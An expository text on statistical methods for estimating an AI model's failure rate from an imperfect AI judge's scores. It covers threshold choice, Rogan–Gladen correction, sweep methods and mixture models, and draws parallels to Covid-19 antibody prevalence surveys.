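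To find the set with the lowest variance, Patrone and Kearsley first hold the flagged share Q fixed. This also fixes the numerator Q(1 − Q), so the best set is the one with the highest J. Since Q = πJ + F, where π is the failure rate and F is the false-positive rate, a higher J at fixed Q means a lower F. The best set therefore reaches a flagged share of Q with as few acceptable responses as possible.

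The evaluator can do this by adding the scores with the highest likelihood ratio first and stopping when the set reaches Q. Any other set of the same size would replace some of these scores with ones that have lower ratios, which would bring in more acceptable responses. Mathematicians call this a bathtub principle, because the set fills up to a level like water. The evaluator then only has to search over one number, the level. Sets with low likelihood ratios don't need a separate search, because a set and its complement have the same variance.

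If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, as it does for the invented judge, the best set is given by an ordinary threshold. The result matters more when the ratio doesn't rise steadily, for instance if a judge gives middling scores to responses it can't interpret and failures are especially common among those. Patrone and Kearsley's argument also covers measurements made up of several numbers, so an evaluator with two judges could choose a region of score pairs instead of setting a threshold for each judge.

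The best level depends on the unknown failure rate. For the invented judge with known error rates, the best threshold is:

- "5 only" for failure rates below 9.6%
- "4 or more" between 9.6% and 54%
- "3 or more" between 54% and 86%
- "2 or more" above 86%

Patrone and Kearsley suggest guessing the failure rate, choosing the best set for that guess, estimating the rate, and then updating the set. An evaluator who expects a failure rate of 5% would start with "5 only". If the corrected rate were 12%, the evaluator would switch to "4 or more". If that threshold then gave 9%, the evaluator would switch back to "5 only".

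This is why Patrone and Kearsley warn that the procedure "will likely never converge in a mathematical sense". The switching does little harm, because the rule only flips between thresholds when their variances are close. A bad guess at the rate does more harm. If the true rate is 2%, "4 or more" has 49% more variance than "5 only". Fixing the number of updates in advance is sensible, since an evaluator who can stop at any point may stop when the answer looks right.

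The proof assumes that the evaluator knows both class score distributions exactly. In the paper's example, a Covid-19 antibody test, Patrone and Kearsley fitted a curve to each class and treated the curves as the true distributions. With small labelled samples, this approach can give the wrong threshold, just as the invented judge's best threshold moved from "4 or more" to "5 only" when the error rates were estimated from 100 labels per class. An evaluator can still guess, estimate and update, but should compare thresholds using the variance formula that includes the labelling terms.

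### Choosing and measuring on the same labels

All these rules except a threshold fixed in advance use labels to choose the threshold. The correction also needs labels to estimate the error rates at that threshold. If an evaluator uses the same labels for both, the judge looks better than it is, because each threshold's estimated J depends partly on chance, and picking the highest estimate favours thresholds that happened to do well in this sample.

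Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) measured this in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, a simulation study of medical tests. When the true sensitivity and specificity at the best threshold were both 84%, choosing the threshold by J with 40 people gave estimates of about 90% for both. With 200 people, the estimates were about 86%.

These errors can be large after the correction. Suppose a judge whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 84% grades a model that fails 10% of the time. The judge flags 22.8% of the responses. An evaluator who believes both figures are 90% calculates a failure rate of (0.228 − 0.10)/0.80, or 16%. With the 86% estimates, the corrected rate is 12.2%. Underestimating the false-positive rate makes the evaluator count some false alarms as failures, and a larger target sample doesn't remove this error.

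The chosen threshold also varies between samples. Bhandari and colleagues (2021), in *Data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimate*, drew repeated samples from a database of 13,255 records for a questionnaire that screens for postnatal depression. The threshold with the highest J ranged from 5 to 17 points in samples of 100, and still ranged from 6 to 14 in samples of 500. If J is nearly flat around its peak, moving the threshold does little harm in itself, but two teams using the same judge could choose different thresholds and report very different flagged shares.

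The bias is smaller when there are few thresholds to choose from. For the invented judge with 100 labels per class, picking the higher of the two tied thresholds overstates J by about 0.02 on average. In Leeflang and colleagues' simulation with the same total number of labels, the overstatement was about 0.04.

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one half of the labels and estimate the error rates on the other half. Collot and colleagues likewise recommend tuning the threshold on labels that aren't used to measure the judge. But at the "5 only" threshold, estimating the error rates from 50 labels per class instead of 100 raises the standard error from 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

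Cross-fitting mostly avoids this problem. The evaluator divides the labeled responses into, say, five groups with the same mix of failures and acceptable responses. For each group, the evaluator chooses a threshold using the other four, then counts how many failures and how many acceptable responses that threshold flags in the remaining group. Every label then contributes to the error-rate estimates without having influenced the threshold applied to its own response.

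If the five thresholds differ, the evaluator calculates the target sample's flagged share at each one and averages the five shares, and averages the sensitivities and false-positive rates in the same way. The Rogan–Gladen formula still holds for these averages because the equation behind it holds at each threshold and is linear in the flagged share, sensitivity and false-positive rate.

QuaPy estimates error rates with five-fold cross-validation by default. Cross-validation matters even more for the classifiers QuaPy was designed for, because they learn from the labelled data. An off-the-shelf AI judge doesn't, so reusing the labelled data to estimate its error rates causes bias only if that data was also used to choose the threshold or tune the judge's prompt.

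Leeflang and colleagues also tried smoothing the ROC curve and assuming a particular distribution for the scores. These methods reduced the bias, but they did worse when their assumptions were wrong. If the evaluator has labels from a previous evaluation, choosing the threshold on those is easier and leaves all the new labels for estimating the error rates.

### Fixing the false-positive rate in advance

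An evaluator could try to avoid estimating the false-positive rate by setting the threshold at the score that only 0.5% of acceptable responses exceed, then using 0.5% in the correction. But such a high percentile is hard to estimate with few labels.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended antibody tests with a specificity of around 99.5%. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* (Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 445 negative and 245 positive blood samples from staff at care facilities in Colorado. At 99.5% specificity, only about two of the 445 negatives should exceed the threshold, so its position depends on a handful of results.

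They compared seven ways to set the threshold. The simplest takes the percentile directly from the observed negatives. Four others fit a normal distribution to the negatives, with or without taking logarithms, and use either the mean and standard deviation or measures based on the median. The last two use extreme value theory, which describes the tails of distributions. One of these uses only the top 10% of negatives and averages how far they exceed the 90th percentile. It assumes that the tail falls off exponentially and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile plus three times this average.

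The team then applied each threshold to blood samples from 186 other nursing staff and corrected the share of positives. The table shows the results for a test of antibodies to the virus's spike protein. The middle columns come from the labelled samples.

| How the threshold was set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, median-based, on logarithms | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
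| Normal | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Normal, median-based | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Normal, on logarithms | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Extreme value, top 5% | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Extreme value, top 10% | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Observed percentile | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The estimates for the same 186 people range from 29% to 64%. The three thresholds that came closest to the target specificity gave the highest estimates, and they caught less than a third of positives. Their J is about 0.3, so the correction more than triples any error in the share of positives. Random error alone could move the 63% estimate by more than ten points in either direction. A gap of over 30 points is still hard to explain by chance, so positives in the two groups may have had different score distributions.

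The less strict thresholds can have a lower specificity than the correction assumes. Pugh and colleagues always put the target specificity of 99.5% into the formula, because estimating the real one would have meant splitting their labels. For the median-based normal method, the labelled data gave a specificity of only 91%. Using that figure would lower the corrected prevalence from 32% to about 26%.

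Pugh and colleagues also compared the two specificity targets in simulations based on the spike test, with 50 labels per class. At a true prevalence of 30%, the top-10% method had a typical error of 9.8 percentage points with the 99.5% target and 2.4 points with the 95% target. At a true prevalence of 5%, the errors were 4.5 and 2.6 points. They recommend the stricter target for identifying individual cases of a rare disease and the less strict one for estimating prevalence.

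This is consistent with the advantage of "5 only" for the invented judge, because that threshold still catches 40% of failures with a false-positive rate of 2%. A strict threshold helps when failures are rare, unless it catches so few of them that J falls sharply.

### Median Sweep

Instead of choosing one threshold, an evaluator can correct the flagged share at many thresholds and combine the results. Forman's version is called Median Sweep:

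1. Use the labelled sample to estimate sensitivity and the false-positive rate at every score that occurs in the target sample.
2. Apply the Rogan–Gladen correction at each of these thresholds.
3. Discard the thresholds where J is 0.25 or less.
4. Take the median of the remaining estimates.

Moreo and colleagues call the version without step 3 Median Sweep and the full version MS2. The discarded thresholds are mostly at the ends of the scale, where the verdict flags almost everything or almost nothing.

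Suppose the invented judge's labelled sample of 100 failures and 100 acceptable responses gives slightly inaccurate error rates:

| Threshold | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated false-positive rate | Flagged share of the target | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.058 | 7.2% |
| 4 or more | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.160 | 8.8% |
| 3 or more | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.310 | 13.1% |
| 2 or more | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.545 | 15.3% |

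All four thresholds have a J of at least 0.25, so Median Sweep keeps them all. The median of their estimates is 10.9%, halfway between 8.8% and 13.1%, which is close to the true rate of 10%.

With the median of the four estimates, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a single threshold, and one outlier has limited effect. But the estimates all come from the same labels and target responses, so their errors tend to be correlated, and combining them removes much less error than averaging four independent studies would.

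The evidence for Median Sweep is mixed. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) reports that a comparison of 24 methods found it the best of those that correct a count. The paper adds that Median Sweep did poorly in another comparison, which used a version of QuaPy with a bug in its Median Sweep code. Firat compared a version for more than two classes with a single ordinary cut. On tweets with only 30 labels per class, Median Sweep had an average error of 11.9 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for the single cut. On a marketing survey with far more labels, Median Sweep was slightly better, at 1.8 points compared with 2.0.

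### Continuous Sweep

The median is hard to analyse mathematically, and the cutoff of 0.25 is arbitrary. Kloos and colleagues designed Continuous Sweep to fix both problems. It works as follows:

1. Fit a smooth distribution, such as a normal curve, to the labelled scores of each class. The two curves give a sensitivity and a false-positive rate at every possible threshold.
2. Find the lowest and highest thresholds where J equals a chosen cutoff.
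3. Calculate the corrected rate at every threshold between them, using the actual flagged share of the target sample.
4. Average these rates over the whole range, by taking the area under their curve and dividing it by the width of the range.

If the two class score distributions are known, the corrected rate is unbiased at every threshold, so the average is unbiased too. Its variance depends on how strongly the estimates at different thresholds move together. For a lower threshold s and a higher threshold t, the covariance of the two corrected rates is

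covariance = [π Se(t)(1 − Se(s)) + (1 − π) F(t)(1 − F(s))] / [n J(s) J(t)]

The variance of Continuous Sweep is the average of this expression over all pairs of thresholds in the range. Kloos and colleagues hold the number of failures in the target sample fixed, so the formula includes only the variance from the judge's mistakes. The variance for the model's general failure rate has an extra term, π(1 − π)/n.

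The formula can also be used to choose the cutoff for J. A low cutoff includes more thresholds, some of them unreliable, while a high cutoff leaves few to average. Kloos and colleagues calculate the variance for different cutoffs and choose the one that gives the lowest variance. They found that the failure rate hardly affected this choice, so they set that rate to 50% in the calculation.

The same approach works for averaging the invented judge's thresholds. The table includes the extra π(1 − π)/n term and uses a failure rate of 10%. The last column is for 2,000 target responses and 100 labels per class.

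| Thresholds averaged | Variance constant, error rates known | Standard error, error rates estimated (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more (alone) | 0.373 | 4.8 |
| 5 only (alone) | 0.378 | 3.8 |
| The two above | 0.295 | 3.6 |
| All except "2 or more" | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| All four | 0.366 | 4.9 |
| All except "5 only" | 0.488 | 6.0 |

When the error rates are known, averaging the two strictest thresholds reduces the variance by about a fifth compared with the best single threshold. When the error rates have to be estimated, that average is barely better than "5 only", and the average of all four thresholds is clearly worse. The lenient thresholds have high false-positive rates, which 100 labels are too few to estimate precisely, and averaging carries that uncertainty into the result.

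Discarding thresholds with a low J doesn't prevent this. "2 or more" has a J of 0.45 and "5 only" has a J of 0.38, so a cutoff of 0.40 would keep the noisier threshold and remove the more useful one. The Youden rule has the same weakness, because J doesn't reflect how many responses the verdict flags. When failures are rare and labels are few, an evaluator would do better to keep or drop thresholds based on their estimated variance.

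Kloos and colleagues ran three sets of simulations with target samples of 100 or 1,000. In the first, both score distributions were normal and known, and Continuous Sweep with an optimized cutoff had a lower error than both versions of Median Sweep in all 54 settings. In the second, they estimated the distributions from 100 or 1,000 labels. The optimized version had the lowest error of the sweep methods in 211 of 324 settings, and Continuous Sweep with the old cutoff of 0.25 had the lowest in the rest. The variance formula used to choose the optimized cutoff doesn't account for errors in the fitted distributions, so that cutoff isn't always the best one in practice.

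The third set used skewed scores to test what happens when the fitted shape is wrong. Continuous Sweep with normal curves became worse than Median Sweep as the skew increased, but with curves that allowed for skew, it was again the best of the sweep methods. Neither kind of curve would fit well if an AI judge gave most responses one of a few scores, whereas Median Sweep makes no assumption about shape.

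Kloos and colleagues also used data from LeQua2022, a quantification competition, with 5,000 labelled product reviews and 5,000 test sets of 250 reviews each. The task was to estimate the share of positive reviews in each test set. Their optimized cutoff for J was 0.40. They compared the two sweeps with DyS, which fits a mixture to the distribution of scores, and SLD, which repeatedly adjusts each item's class probability and the overall rate until the two are consistent.

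| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| SLD | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| DyS | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| Continuous Sweep | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| Median Sweep | 2.9 | 0.21 |

Continuous Sweep was closer to the true share than Median Sweep in 2,957 of the 5,000 test sets, a modest advantage. SLD had a lower error than every sweep method in all the simulations, and its lead over Continuous Sweep was largest when the true share was close to 0 or 1, which is where most safety evaluations fall. SLD and DyS use the scores directly and need no threshold. These results are for a conventional classifier with thousands of labels, and the methods might rank differently with an AI judge and a few hundred labels.

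## Fitting a mixture to the score distribution

SLD and DyS can do without a threshold because the scores in the target sample are a blend of two groups' scores. For every score s,

g(s) = π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s)

Here g(s) is the share of target responses with score s, f₁(s) is the share of failures with that score, f₀(s) is the share of acceptable responses with that score, and π is the failure rate. Once the evaluator has estimated f₁ and f₀ from the labelled sample, only π is unknown. The evaluator then finds the π that brings the right side closest to the left, without deciding whether any particular target response failed. The equation requires label shift, meaning that f₁ and f₀ are the same in the labelled and target samples.

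Summing the mixture equation over all scores at or above a threshold gives q = π Se + (1 − π) FPR, the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction. Using a threshold therefore amounts to fitting the mixture with only two score categories.

### The average score

The simplest way to use all the scores is to average them. Averages mix in the same proportions as the distributions do, so the target's average score is π times the failures' average plus (1 − π) times the acceptable responses' average. For the invented judge, failures average 3.90, acceptable responses 1.87 and the target sample 2.073:

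π = (2.073 − 1.87) / (3.90 − 1.87) = 0.203 / 2.03 = 0.10

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with average scores in place of flagged shares. It works for any numerical score, including a badly calibrated probability, because the two class averages already include the miscalibration. Quantification researchers call the version for classifier probabilities "probabilistic adjusted classify and count".

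The mean-score estimate is also the average of the corrected rates at the four thresholds, weighted by Youden's J. A score from 1 to 5 equals one plus the number of thresholds it reaches, so the denominator of 2.03 is the sum of the four J values (0.38 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.45).

The average score gives a less precise estimate than one might hope because it treats the steps between scores as equal. Going from 1 to 2 raises the likelihood ratio from 0.1 to 0.4, and both scores still point to an acceptable response, while going from 4 to 5 raises it from 3.75 to 20. The average therefore picks up a lot of noise from the bottom of the scale. When the class averages are known, its variance constant is 0.371, almost the same as the 0.373 of the best single threshold. With 2,000 target responses and 100 labels per class, its standard error is 4.9 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for "5 only".

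### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood chooses the failure rate that makes the observed target scores most probable. If n(s) is the number of target responses with score s, the evaluator maximizes

log-likelihood = Σ n(s) log[π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s)]

where the sum runs over all scores. With fixed class distributions this function has a single peak, so a simple search over π from 0 to 1 finds it. The traditional method is expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between two calculations. The first uses the current guess of π to work out the probability that a response with score s is a failure:

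w(s) = π f₁(s) / [π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s)]

The second averages these probabilities over the target sample to get a new π:

new π = Σ g(s) w(s)

The table shows one step for the invented judge, starting from a deliberately bad guess of 50%.

| Score | Share of the target sample, g | Probability of failure, w | g × w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.091 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.286 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.075 |
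| 4 | 0.102 | 0.789 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.952 | 0.055 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.319 |

The new estimate is 31.9%. The next three steps give 22.3%, 17.3% and 14.5%, and after 14 steps the estimate is within 0.1 percentage points of 10%.

Maximum likelihood is equivalent to a mean-score estimate with better-chosen numbers. At the peak of the likelihood, it replaces each score s with a number proportional to [f₁(s) − f₀(s)] / g(s). For the invented judge at a failure rate of 10%, the scores 1 to 5 become −0.99, −0.64, 0, 2.16 and 6.55, so the step from 4 to 5 is more than twelve times as large as the step from 1 to 2. If the class distributions are known, no other standard method has lower variance with the same scores in large samples. This limit follows from the Fisher information.

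SLD runs the same two calculations. *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2024) describes it as a form of EM that starts with a classifier's probability for each item instead of with class distributions. If a probability is calibrated on the labelled sample, dividing its odds by the overall odds of failure in that sample gives the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀, which is all the first calculation needs. SLD can therefore handle scores that take thousands of values, but any miscalibration in the probabilities carries over into its estimate.

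### When the class distributions are estimates

The calculation so far treats f₁ and f₀ as exact, but in practice they are estimated from the labelled sample. In the Median Sweep example, the 100 labelled failures were split 4, 12, 16, 26 and 42 across scores 1 to 5, and the 100 acceptable responses were split 53, 24, 12, 8 and 3. With these slightly wrong distributions, the average score gives a failure rate of 11.3% and maximum likelihood gives 9.2%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

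Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, estimate the class distributions and the failure rate together. Their method, Precise Quantifier, sorts the scores into bins and adds the labelled counts to the log-likelihood:

Σ { n(s) log[π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s)] + m₁(s) log f₁(s) + m₀(s) log f₀(s) }

Here m₁(s) and m₀(s) are the numbers of labelled failures and labelled acceptable responses in each bin. The target scores can now shift the class distributions slightly if that improves the overall fit. The method draws the failure rate and the class distributions from their joint posterior, so the interval for the failure rate includes the uncertainty from both samples.

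Maximizing this joint likelihood for the example, with 2,000 target responses, gives 8.1%. The joint fit gives less weight to the low scores, because a small error in the share of acceptable responses at score 1 (53%) affects a large part of the target sample. It gives more weight to the score of 5, where the corrected rate was only 7.2%. In this sample, that happens to move the estimate further from the truth, but over many large samples the joint fit has the lower variance.

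Using more than two scores also lets us check whether the mixture fits. With a single threshold, some value of π exactly fits any flagged share between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, so the fit can't be tested. Five scores give four independent shares, and estimating π uses one, which leaves three degrees of freedom for a chi-squared test. The test must allow for noise in the labels. In the example, treating the class distributions as fixed gives a statistic of 17.7, well above the usual cut-off of 7.8, which would wrongly suggest that the judge behaves differently on the two samples. The joint fit gives a statistic of about 1.

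Precise Quantifier starts with uniform priors, which act like one imaginary labelled response per bin in each class. With eight bins and only 20 labelled failures, these would make up more than a quarter of the evidence about f₁. Igiraneza and colleagues recommend choosing bins that each contain the same number of labelled items. They found this more robust to systematic errors in the scores than using bins of equal width.

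Igiraneza and colleagues tested the method on simulated scores, data on HIV resistance to antibodies, and product and film reviews. They found that its advantage in precision grew as the classifier separated the classes better and as the labelled sample grew relative to the target sample. AI-judge evaluations usually have few labels and many target responses, so the advantage is likely to be smallest there.

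### Matching histograms

The evaluator can also choose the π that minimizes the distance between the two sides of the mixture equation, instead of maximizing a likelihood. Forman proposed this in 2005, using cumulative distributions, which give the share of scores up to each point. He tried values of π from 0 to 1 in small steps.

One of Forman's versions is equivalent to minimizing the sum of the absolute gaps between the cumulative distributions. At each threshold, the gap is J times the difference between π and the corrected rate. For evenly spaced scores, the best π is therefore the J-weighted median of the corrected rates, which makes the method similar to Median Sweep. In the example it gives 13.1%, the corrected rate at "3 or more".

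HDy, which González-Castro and colleagues published in 2013, compares ordinary histograms using the Hellinger distance. If h(s) is the mixture's predicted share of responses at score s, the distance is

√(1 − Σ √(g(s) h(s)))

This distance is zero when the two histograms are identical and one when they have no scores in common. DyS lets the user choose which distance to use. In the paper that introduced DyS, the Topsøe distance, which compares each histogram with the average of the two, often gave the best results.

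In the example, both distances give 9.1%, almost the same as maximum likelihood. The results are close because, when the fit is good, each of the three methods approximately minimizes the same sum, in which the squared gap at each score is divided by the share of responses there. A gap of one percentage point therefore matters more at a score of 5, which few responses get, than at a score of 1. Minimizing another distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives exactly the maximum-likelihood estimate. The choice of distance starts to matter when no mixture fits well, because the methods then weight the gaps differently.

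The number of bins can matter more than the choice of distance. With two bins, every distance gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate as long as that estimate lies between 0 and 1. With many bins, each holds so few labelled responses that the histograms become mostly noise. The original HDy fits the mixture with 10, 20 and so on up to 110 bins and takes the median of the 11 estimates. "DyS: A Framework for Mixture Models in Quantification" argues that the best number is usually below 20. If the judge rates responses from 1 to 5, each rating can be its own bin, but if it returns a token probability, the number of bins has to be chosen.

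### Replacing bars with smooth curves

Kernel density estimation gives a smooth score distribution for each class without using bins. It puts a small bell curve on every labelled score and adds up the curves in each class. The analyst still has to choose the width of the curves, called the bandwidth. Moreo and colleagues found that the error of their kernel method, KDEy, changed gradually with the bandwidth, whereas adding a few bins to a histogram sometimes changed the error abruptly.

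KDEy has a version that minimizes the Hellinger distance and one that maximizes the likelihood. The Hellinger version smooths the labelled and target scores by the same amount, so the mixture equation still holds. The likelihood version smooths only the labelled scores, which biases the estimate if the bandwidth is large. With known class distributions and a bandwidth of half a point, its estimate for the invented judge would be 8.5% instead of 10%, regardless of the number of target responses. For a five-point rating, a plain histogram is safer.

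Moreo and colleagues designed KDEy for problems with more than two classes, but they also tested it on 29 two-class datasets from the public UCI repository and on the LeQua2022 reviews. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

| Method | UCI datasets | LeQua2022 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, corrected | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Average probability, corrected | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| HDy | 8.3 | 2.7 |
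| Histograms, Hellinger distance, tuned bins | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Histograms, Topsøe distance, tuned bins | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Kernel densities, Hellinger distance | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Kernel densities, likelihood | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| SLD | 5.1 | 2.4 |

The corrected average beat the corrected threshold on both, so in these tests the extra information in the probabilities helped even without a mixture fit. HDy was worse than a single threshold on the UCI datasets, but tuning the number of bins fixed this. On the reviews, which had thousands of labels, the last five methods were within 0.1 points of each other.

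These results favour using the scores, but like the earlier comparison with the sweeps, they come from a trained classifier rather than an AI judge. Moreo and colleagues chose the bins and bandwidths with additional labelled data, and an evaluator with 200 labels can't do much tuning. The test sets covered the whole range of class shares, so a low average error is weak evidence of accuracy when failures are rare.

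### Mixtures with few or no labels

The methods so far use labels to estimate the score distributions of both failures and acceptable responses. Labelled failures are often the hardest to get, but if the mixture is fitted to the target scores alone, the failure rate is not identified, meaning that different rates can fit the scores equally well. The invented judge's target scores fit a failure rate of 10% with the class distributions given earlier. They fit equally well if 5.8% of responses failed, every failure scored 5 and no acceptable response did. They also fit if 16% failed and every failure scored 4 or 5. A larger target sample would not help to choose between these explanations.

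Labelled acceptable responses narrow the range. Suppose the evaluator knows that exactly half of acceptable responses score 1, and 45.5% of all responses in the target sample score 1. Acceptable responses that score 1 make up (1 − π) × 0.50 of the target sample. This share can't exceed 0.455, so 1 − π is at most 0.91 and the failure rate is at least 9%. This lower bound requires no labelled failures, and it's close to the true 10% because failures rarely score 1. But it is very sensitive to errors in f₀. If the 50% came from 100 labelled responses, its sampling error alone would give the bound a standard error of about nine percentage points.

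To get a single estimate without labelled failures, the evaluator has to assume something about the shape of the distributions. A common choice is a normal curve for each class. The fit estimates five numbers from the target scores: the failure rate, two averages and two spreads. With enough data, it can recover two different normal curves from their mixture. But it doesn't show which curve belongs to the failures, so the evaluator also has to assume that failures score higher on average.

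How well this works depends on how much the curves overlap. Suppose 10% of responses fail and both classes have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. If the class averages are 2.5 apart, the area under the ROC curve is 0.96. The failures then stretch the upper tail, giving the combined distribution a skewness (a measure of asymmetry) of 0.58, compared with zero for a normal curve. In a sample of 2,000, the standard error of the skewness is about 0.05, so the asymmetry is easy to detect.

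If the averages are only 1 apart, the area is 0.76 and the skewness falls to 0.06, barely more than the random error. Even with unlimited data, such a small skewness would be weak evidence of failures, because slightly asymmetric acceptable scores could produce the same skewness when no responses failed. In that case, a fit that assumes normal curves would report a group of failures that doesn't exist.

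As with Continuous Sweep, normal curves fit an AI judge's coarse scores poorly. They may fit the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits better than the probability, because the difference is unbounded. But the evaluator would need labels to check the fit, and those labels might be better used to estimate the class distributions directly.

Many applications therefore combine labels with assumptions. They use labelled data to fix some features of the class distributions and estimate the rest from the target sample. Covid-19 antibody surveys are one example.

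### Simulated antibody surveys

An antibody survey estimates how many people have had an infection by measuring antibody levels in blood samples. The antibody level corresponds to the judge score, and a past infection corresponds to a failure. Samples taken before the pandemic serve as the examples labelled acceptable, and samples from confirmed cases serve as the labelled failures.

In *Estimating the cumulative incidence of SARS-CoV-2 with imperfect serological tests*, Bouman, Riou and colleagues (2021) compared a mixture model against thresholds in simulated surveys of 10,000 people, of whom 1%, 4% or 8% had been infected. They varied the area under the ROC curve from 0.8 to 1 and simulated 5,000 labelled samples per class. For the mixture, they estimated the class distributions with kernel densities and the infection rate by maximum likelihood. They tested two thresholds, one with the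 highest J and one with 99% specificity, and applied either the Rogan–Gladen correction or a Bayesian version of it to each.

The Rogan–Gladen estimates were right on average but varied more than the mixture's, and some were negative when infections were rare or the test was poor. The Bayesian estimates were slightly too high in those conditions, probably because of their uniform priors, and their intervals were wider than the mixture's. When the infection rate rose from 1.5% to 15% between two surveys, the mixture's estimate of the tenfold increase also varied less. Comparing the failure rates of two AI models is a similar problem.

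This is good evidence that a mixture can beat common thresholds when the labelled classes are large and representative. The simulation favoured the mixture, because the labelled and survey samples came from the same distributions. It also left out the threshold with the lowest variance, so part of the mixture's advantage may reflect a poor choice of threshold.

Bouman and colleagues then looked at how much data the mixture needs. They counted a survey as successful if the estimate was within 25% of the true rate and the true rate was within two standard deviations of the estimate. With an infection rate of 8%, 5,000 labels per class and an area under the curve of 0.975, 90% of surveys with 1,000 people succeeded. With an area of 0.9, reaching 90% took 3,000 people. Below 0.9, even 10,000 people were not enough.

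The number of labels mattered as much. In a survey of 10,000 people, reaching the same success rate took 750 labels per class when the area under the curve was 0.975 and 2,500 when it was 0.9. The invented judge has an area of 0.88 and 100 labels per class, so its estimates would be imprecise even without a threshold.

To get a confidence interval, the team resampled the labelled data and refitted both class distributions, then resampled the survey and re-estimated the infection rate. An evaluator can do the same with judge scores. Resampling only the target sample would leave out the uncertainty that comes from the labelled data.

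### A missing group of cases

Both the correction and the ordinary mixture need labelled cases that are representative. Confirmed Covid-19 cases tended to be severe, with higher antibody levels than mild infections. When Bouman and colleagues simulated a population where a fifth of infections were asymptomatic but all labelled cases were severe, the ordinary mixture's estimates were too low. Labelled failures can be unrepresentative in the same way if they come from prompts designed to provoke blatant misbehaviour.

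They then added a third component to the mixture:

g(s) = π₁ f₁(s) + π₂ f₂(s) + (1 − π₁ − π₂) f₀(s)

f₁ is the distribution of severe cases and f₂ that of the missing group. The fit estimated the average of f₂ and both rates from the survey itself, which removed the bias in the total infection rate. The split between severe and asymptomatic cases was harder to estimate when their antibody levels overlapped. Bouman and colleagues recommend always trying such an extra component and using a likelihood-ratio test to check whether it improves the fit by more than chance would.

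The simulation was much easier than grading AI responses. Severe cases and uninfected people did not overlap, so any group in between was easy to detect. With an ordinary judge, acceptable responses already fill the middle of the scale, and a group of moderate failures could go undetected among them.

The team tried the extra component on real data from a survey of 2,766 people in Geneva in April and May 2020 (Bouman, Kadelka and colleagues, 2022, *Applying mixture model methods to SARS-CoV-2 serosurvey data from Geneva*). The labelled samples came from 326 people before the pandemic and 181 confirmed cases, about half of them hospitalized.

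| Version of the mixture | Estimated infection rate |
|---|---|
| Hospitalized cases only | 7.7% |
| Other cases only | 8.4% |
| Both groups as separate components | 8.1% |
| Different kernel for smoothing | 8.7% |
| Extra component with unknown average and spread | 9.3% |

The main estimate of 8.1% had a confidence interval from 6.8% to 9.9%, so all five versions are compatible. They are also in line with an earlier threshold analysis, in which the weekly rate rose from 4.6% to 10.9% over the survey. In the mixture, about half of the cases resembled hospitalized patients, but the interval for that share covered most of the range from 0 to 100% because the two groups' antibody levels overlapped heavily.

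The extra component significantly improved the fit, but it was at the low end of the antibody scale instead of between uninfected people and known cases. Bouman and colleagues concluded that the pre-pandemic samples didn't match the uninfected people in the survey. The model still counted the extra component as infections, which is why its estimate was the highest. A likelihood-ratio test can show that a component is missing, but not whether it consists of failures. For AI responses, an expert can check this directly by labeling some of the responses whose scores fall in the new component.

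### Surveys in Kenya

Bottomley, Otiende and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying previous SARS-CoV-2 infection through mixture modelling of antibody levels*, went further and didn't use confirmed cases to set the shape of the infected class. They reanalysed surveys of Kenyan blood donors, health workers, lorry drivers and pregnant women. On a logarithmic scale, they assumed a normal curve for uninfected people and a skewed normal curve for infected people. Two such curves are hard to separate when they overlap, so the team added three constraints:

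- The spread of the uninfected curve was equal to the spread in 910 samples from before the pandemic.
- The infected curve had the higher average, with a prior that made very large gaps between the averages unlikely.
- Another prior ruled out strong skew in the infected curve.

The team estimated everything else from the survey data. For comparison, they ran a standard threshold analysis with a sensitivity of 93%, measured on 174 confirmed cases, and a specificity of 99%.

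The mixture's estimates of past infection were on average 1.44 times as high as the threshold's. The fitted curves imply that the threshold detected 65% of infected people on average, rather than 93%. This difference explains nearly all of the gap, because the correction divides by J, and replacing 0.93 with 0.65 raises the result by a factor of about 1.4. Confirmed cases had given blood about three weeks after their test, when antibody levels are high, while many people in the surveys had probably been infected months before.

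*Sero-surveillance for IgG to SARS-CoV-2 at antenatal care clinics*, a study of 2,981 women at three Kenyan hospitals, found smaller gaps. For October 2021, the mixture and the corrected threshold gave 74% and 71% in Busia, and 72% and 63% in Kilifi.

Neither study could check its estimates against the true infection rate. The mixture would give a higher estimate if the confirmed cases were unrepresentative, but also if it counted some uninfected people as infected. Its intervals were generally wider, especially for lorry drivers, where the two curves overlapped most. This is the opposite of what happened in Bouman and colleagues' simulations, because the infected curve in the Kenyan mixture had to be estimated from the survey instead of from thousands of labelled cases.

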